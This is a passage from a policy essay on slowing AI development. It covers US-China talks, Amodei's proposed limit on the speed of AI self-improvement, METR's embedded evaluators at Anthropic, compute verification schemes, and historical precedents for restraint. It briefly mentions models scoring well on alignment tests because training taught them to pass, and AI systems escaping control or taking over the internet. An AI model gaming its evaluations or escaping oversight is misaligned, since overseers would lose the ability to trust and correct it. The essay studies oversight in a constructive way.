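The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Without written terms, neither government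 can check whether the other is complying.

It is unclear to what extent China's government and companies believe they are in the race that Americans describe. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, and that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for it than money. Yet the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people use AI, which is closer to Sacks's contest for customers than to Aschenbrenner's contest for dominance. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected a few months' lead to decide the future. However, a company that is behind may give models away to win users, and might stop once it was ahead.

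Amodei has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared such a limit to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent.

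Lifland's estimates give some support to the claim about cost. Amodei wants a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a new model helps build its successor. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are shorter than a seven-month lead, though he stresses that the figures are very uncertain. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Using the same method, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he suspects this figure is slightly too low.

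The missile comparison is weaker, because Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout applies to a speed limit too. A country that secretly ignored the limit would gain most where the limit mattered most. But a speed limit, unlike a halt, keeps both sides moving. If one country caught the other cheating after two months, it could resume full speed from a position not far behind, though this depends on detecting the cheating.

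### How embedded evaluators work

Within the United States, embedded evaluators are the main tool for catching a company that breaks its promises. An outsider who tests only finished models can't see what a company is training next, or whether its researchers already use a model that it has declined to release. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. They would have offices, badges and company laptops.

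Anthropic's earlier arrangements were much narrower. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

The new terms came in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team can use much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can remove information in categories fixed in advance,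 and it decides what belongs in those categories.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside organizations, METR among them. Google and Meta have taken at least some of the same steps. They joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a trial, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. A single evaluator working inside several rivals could reassure each of them about the others.

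### What evaluators can publish, and what they can stop

The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It is a good sign that METR published even a limited disagreement with its host.

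The public could not see most of the reasons, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That purpose is reasonable, since an evaluation that taught rivals how to go faster would undermine its own aim. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points they would most like to check, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation.

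One detail did get through about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version of the report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the triggers for Anthropic's conditional promises. If outsiders had not had access to the company, nobody else would have known how close Anthropic thought it was to that trigger.

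The comparison with banks, which both Amodei and Anthropic have made, is only partly right. Examiners inside a bank keep most of their findings secret, but the government can fine the bank or order it to stop what it is doing. METR, which is there because Anthropic invited it, may publish most of its conclusions but can't stop a training run or a release.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no. The essay objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which would disqualify a financial auditor. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. The staffing objection is hard to dismiss, since METR had six people inside Anthropic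 when the company moved more than 100 to safety work in a single month. Six people may be enough to confirm that a large training run has not started, but not to follow everything that thousands of people and their AI agents are doing.

A law could fix the lack of authority, as Amodei proposed in November. Anthropic has promised to publish a plan by 15 December for how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. But a law could not fix the lack of good measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can support. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and a model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, complains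 that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She adds that evaluators who test a model without the software around it may miss what it can do as an agent.

### Checking a limit on speed

Evaluators can therefore check promises about conduct much better than promises about safety. This is one attraction of Lifland's preferred method, which is to limit the computing power that a company uses for research. Checking that limit only requires somebody to count computing power, while the rule that Amodei prefers requires somebody to judge whether safeguards have kept up with abilities.

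The counting is fairly simple inside a cooperative company. Large data centers use software that assigns chips to jobs and keeps records. An evaluator could compare those records with the number of chips the company owns and the electricity it uses, and ask about any chips the records don't account for.

Checking an unwilling company or a foreign government is much harder. Shavit (2023) proposed a three-part system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same snapshots.

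Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the snapshots. If 1% of the snapshots came from a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Large violations would be easier to catch than small ones, which is what inspectors need as long as dangerous training takes a great many chips.

Much of this does not exist yet. Companies have already installed millions of chips that save no such snapshots, and engineers would have to make any new mechanism hard to tamper with. Both governments would also have to believe that it wouldn't leak their secrets.

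Checking promises has become harder because AI now does part of the research. Training a large model used to look distinctive because thousands of chips constantly exchanged data. But a thousand AI agents looking for better training methods look much like a thousand agents working for customers. An evaluator who can read the agents' instructions can tell the difference, but someone who sees only electricity use and network traffic may not be able to. Algorithms also keep improving, so a limit that worked when it was set might be too loose within a year.

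| Promise | Who could check it | Possible in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| An American company delays a training run | Embedded evaluators | Yes, where the company admits them |
| It waits before using a new model for research | Embedded evaluators with access to internal records | Probably |
| It limits the computing power it uses for research | The same, with counts of chips and electricity | Probably, but untested between rivals |
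| It builds only models that are safe enough | Nobody yet, for lack of agreed measures | No |
| A Chinese company keeps to the same limits | Foreign inspectors or tamper-resistant chips | No |

The premise about outsiders is true of a long slowdown. If the United States alone gave up several years of progress, it would not stay ahead unless Chinese developers depend on copying more than most people think. But Chinese competition doesn't prevent a slowdown of a few months, and it can't explain why American companies have not agreed on one.

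The assumption of secrecy no longer holds for companies that have given evaluators access. It still holds between the American and Chinese governments, and better inspection tools alone would not change that, because both governments would have to let inspectors use them. Parrack and Lifland would each use part of the American lead to gain time, but only Lifland's plan needs China's agreement to work as intended.

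## What other industries and technologies show about restraint

Companies, scientists and even hostile governments have given up valuable things because they were dangerous. These cases contradict a claim sometimes made by people who call the AI race unavoidable, that competitors will always build a valuable enough technology as fast as they can. In other cases, the parties promised restraint and then cheated, or made promises that required very little of them. AI development resembles some of these cases much more than others.

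### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than a dozen possible examples, including fracking and human genetic engineering, but the group has investigated only three.

One technology that people have held back from using is geoengineering, or cooling the planet artificially. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Nobody has done it, and climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even the experiments that would have to come first. Many countries have also blocked nuclear power plants, in some cases giving up tens of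 billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, nobody deliberately infected volunteers to test a vaccine until several vaccines had been approved, although such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

These cases refute the supposed law, but they are weaker evidence about AI companies. Korzekwa's main reservation is that it's unclear who would have profited. A vaccine maker might have earned little extra by finishing a month earlier, and much of the benefit of nuclear power is better public health, which no utility can sell. AI companies expect to keep much of the gain from their work. Regulators also imposed most of the restraint on vaccines and nuclear power, so no company had to trust its competitors to hold back.

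The restraint was not always wise, either. Korzekwa thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support the current American rules on nuclear safety, and faster vaccine trials would probably have saved many lives. Norms can also weaken quickly. Scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering until 2006, when prominent researchers broke the taboo. Two years later the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

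### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the public lost trust in every company that ran a reactor. By December those companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did so because each company's future depended on the least careful of the others. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had operated in isolation.

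The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted oil companies to set up something similar to INPO. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked. A team of about 20 people, about a third of them borrowed from other companies' plants for the inspection, visited each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. The team spent two weeks on site, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

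The companies' shared insurer also charged more to cover plants with bad grades. It would have considered dropping any company that left INPO, but none ever left.

INPO also had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. This happened in 1988, more than eight years after INPO began, and the oil spill commission treats it as the moment the industry learned that INPO had real power.

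American reactors did become much safer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* (2009) reports that events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from more than 500 a year to about 50. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed. The regulator credits its own stricter rules, and because every company joined INPO, there are no non-members for comparison. Companies also had a financial reason to improve safety, since a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently and that the industry pays for its services.

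James Ellis, who once ran INPO, doubts that others can copy it. His *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) lists the advantages nuclear operators had. They served different regions and so competed less, they used nearly identical technology, and they had no secrets to keep from one another. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. A household could not easily change its electricity supplier after Three Mile Island, but a business that loses faith in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day. A rival's accident may therefore bring an AI company new customers as well as new regulations.

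INPO was also expensive. It had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, roughly ten times what the Frontier Model Forum allocated to research in its first three years.

### What the chemical industry promised

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

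Responsible Care included more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and reported on its own progress. No outsider had to check the reports. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the rules, but it never did so in the program's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether joining the chemical industry's Responsible Care program led companies to pollute less. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members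 then improved more slowly than non-members.

The second finding is less certain than the first, because the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They were more confident that the program had not made members improve faster. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half in those years, so companies were evidently able to pollute less. King and Lenox suspect that Responsible Care worked partly as a smoke screen, because a dirty company that joined looked much like a clean one.

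The program may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents a year per 100 plants. This may be because an explosion is very expensive for the company that causes it, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

In 2005 the association began to require certification by outsiders, but this seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. An auditor who confirms that a company follows its own plan can't help much if the plan is weak. AI companies face the same danger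 because they have been quicker to admit evaluators than to agree on limits for the evaluators to check.

King has since concluded that successful programs combine impartial checks with outside pressure, such as a threat of regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The oil spill commission's examples of failure fit this view. In 2004 American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The regulators abandoned it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities avoided regulation of toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

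### Biologists who stopped

Biologists provide the clearest example of competitors who agreed to stop. In the early 1970s they learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that it might create dangerous new germs. The biochemist Paul Berg at first held back alone. A colleague had warned him that genes from a tumor virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg could not be sure his staff were safe. Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others continued their work, and by the summer of 1973 they had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

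In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to halt certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004). About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued detailed rules in July 1976.

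This halt was easier to keep than a halt in AI would be, partly because it was short and covered only some experiments. The NIH also paid for most of the research and could have cut off funding to anyone who ignored the rules that followed. And scientists compete largely for credit, which they get by publishing, so anyone who broke the halt would have had to reveal it to get credit for the work. An AI company can profit from a model without telling anyone how the model was made.

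There was already commercial interest in the basic technique, however. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer's efforts to commercialize it led to the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Private companies that took no NIH money later followed the NIH rules voluntarily.

The scientists had selfish reasons too. *Trust in Science* (2017) quotes Berg as saying that they feared a public debate would lead to crippling restrictions on their field. By 2004 he doubted that another Asilomar could settle newer disputes, because these often involved economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement. The dangers of recombinant DNA had turned out to be minimal, so the pause had protected people from very little, though it had few drawbacks.

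Scientists have kept to another restriction for much longer without a binding worldwide agreement. Most of them oppose editing human genes in ways children would inherit, and in 2015 a group that included veterans of Asilomar asked researchers to hold off. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

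The norm against genetically modifying humans survived He Jiankui's experiment. Grace cites such modification as a technology that countries barely pursue even though it could make them more competitive. But He Jiankui worked in secret, and the world found out only after the gene-edited girls were born. A norm can recover from a breach like that, but there might be no chance to recover if the breach were a superintelligence that nobody could control.

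### Treaties between enemies

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the deadline in 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Each country posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories and could inspect bases at short notice.

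The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The two sides had carried out the treaty while inspections were in place, and it collapsed after they ended. This suggests that inspections may have helped, but relations between the two countries had also become much worse.

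The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, provides for no inspections. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) consider it a remarkable achievement. They note that it has 188 member states and that they know of no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological weapon. Their assessment leaves out the worst violation, by the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist from the program defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

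AI training, like work on biological weapons, may be harder to recognize than a missile. A laboratory that grows bacteria may be making vaccines or weapons, and Korzekwa points out that a data center training an AI model may likewise be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. But a data center is harder to hide than a laboratory.

Aschenbrenner claims that a ban on superintelligence would collapse. The success of the INF Treaty does not refute this, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept so many other nuclear weapons that cheating would have gained them little. The Soviet biological weapons program gives his claim some support, since it violated the Biological Weapons Convention for years, but it did not give the Soviet Union the sort of dominance he expects from AI.

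### How long cartels last

Competitors have agreed to hold back for profit as well as for safety. Members of a cartel face much the same temptation to cheat as AI companies would if they agreed to limit the pace of development, and no court will enforce a cartel's agreement. Yet antitrust authorities still find cartels to prosecute, which shows that competitors can sometimes restrain themselves.

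The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in 2006 and found that they last about five years on average. Many break up within a year, while others survive for decades. Cheating destroyed some cartels, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. The cartels that lasted had found ways to adjust their agreements as conditions changed.

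Five years is much longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, but an agreement among AI developers would probably be harder to sustain than a cartel. A successful cartel brings its members extra profit every month, whereas an agreement to slow down would reward developers mainly with a lower risk of disaster, and most of that benefit would go to other people. AI also changes faster than the markets for most goods, so developers would have to revise their agreement more often. The five-year average is itself uncertain, because economists can study only the cartels that have been discovered.

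### How AI development compares

The table compares the agreements and norms on five features that might explain how they turned out. The last two rows cover AI as of December 2026. The grades are rough, especially those for what a party could gain by cheating.

| Case | Parties | Could others see cheating? | Gain from cheating | Did one party's accident hurt the others? | Enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
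| INPO | 26 companies around 2010 | Yes | Small | Yes, badly | Regulator and insurer | Much safer plants |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Rarely | Moderate | Yes, in reputation | Weak | No faster fall in pollution |
| Recombinant DNA | One research field | Usually, on publication | Moderate | Yes | Main funder | Kept for seven months |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists worldwide | Sometimes too late | Small so far | Yes, in reputation | National laws | One known offender |
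| INF Treaty | 2 states at first | Yes, until 2001 | Small | Little | Only the other side | Carried out, later collapsed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 188 states | Hardly | Unclear | Possibly | Weak | Soviet Union cheated |
| American AI developers | About 5 companies | Partly | Very large | Partly | Weak | No agreed limit |
| United States and China on AI | 2 states | Hardly | Very large | Yes, if AI escaped control | None | No agreed limit |

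AI developers' main advantage is that there are few of them. Five companies can negotiate more easily than the 26 that belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations around 2010, though this advantage would shrink if many others caught up. Cheating is also becoming easier to detect at American companies that let in outside evaluators, but the Chinese and American governments can see little of each other's work.

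AI differs most from the successful cases in the size of the prize. INPO never asked companies to give up what they were competing for, and it didn't limit how quickly they could build a better reactor. The moratorium on recombinant DNA slowed research, but only for months and before the field was worth much money. Competitors in the safety agreements never gave up a prize as large as the one AI developers expect.

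Shared exposure, which resembles what Askell and colleagues call "shared downside", is harder to assess. An AI system that escaped control might harm everyone, which would make developers depend on one another's safety even more than nuclear operators did. Smaller accidents, however, may hurt only the company responsible. Amodei had to urge other developers to treat the attack on Hugging Face as their own fault, whereas nuclear executives in 1979 needed much less persuading. If governments responded to the next accident by restricting every developer, the companies would have a stronger reason to police one another.

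American developers also lack a strong enforcer, but this could change faster than the other features. The US government has reportedly held back some models already, and Congress could create a regulator with the power to do so openly. No higher authority could enforce an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, but the INF Treaty also lacked one. Each side relied on inspection and on its ability to rearm if the other cheated.

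In the successful cases, cheating tended to be easy to see, the prize small or the enforcer strong. Often more than one of these was true, so six cases can't show which matters most. The chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that better checks are not enough by themselves. The cases show that competitors sometimes hold back, but they give much less reason to expect that AI developers will do so without outside pressure.

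AI is a harder case than even the closest precedents because restraint has to take hold sooner and allow fewer failures. INPO needed more than eight years to establish its authority, while Amodei feared in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Korzekwa warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as successful as that in nuclear power would still not be good enough.

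Nuclear power offers one encouraging precedent for relations with China. In 1989, before the Cold War had ended, reactor operators from both sides founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants. Three years earlier, the explosion at Chernobyl had shown that an accident in one country could spread radiation across many others and turn people far away against nuclear power. American and Chinese AI developers could set up something similar without waiting for a disaster, but both INPO and the world association were founded only after one.
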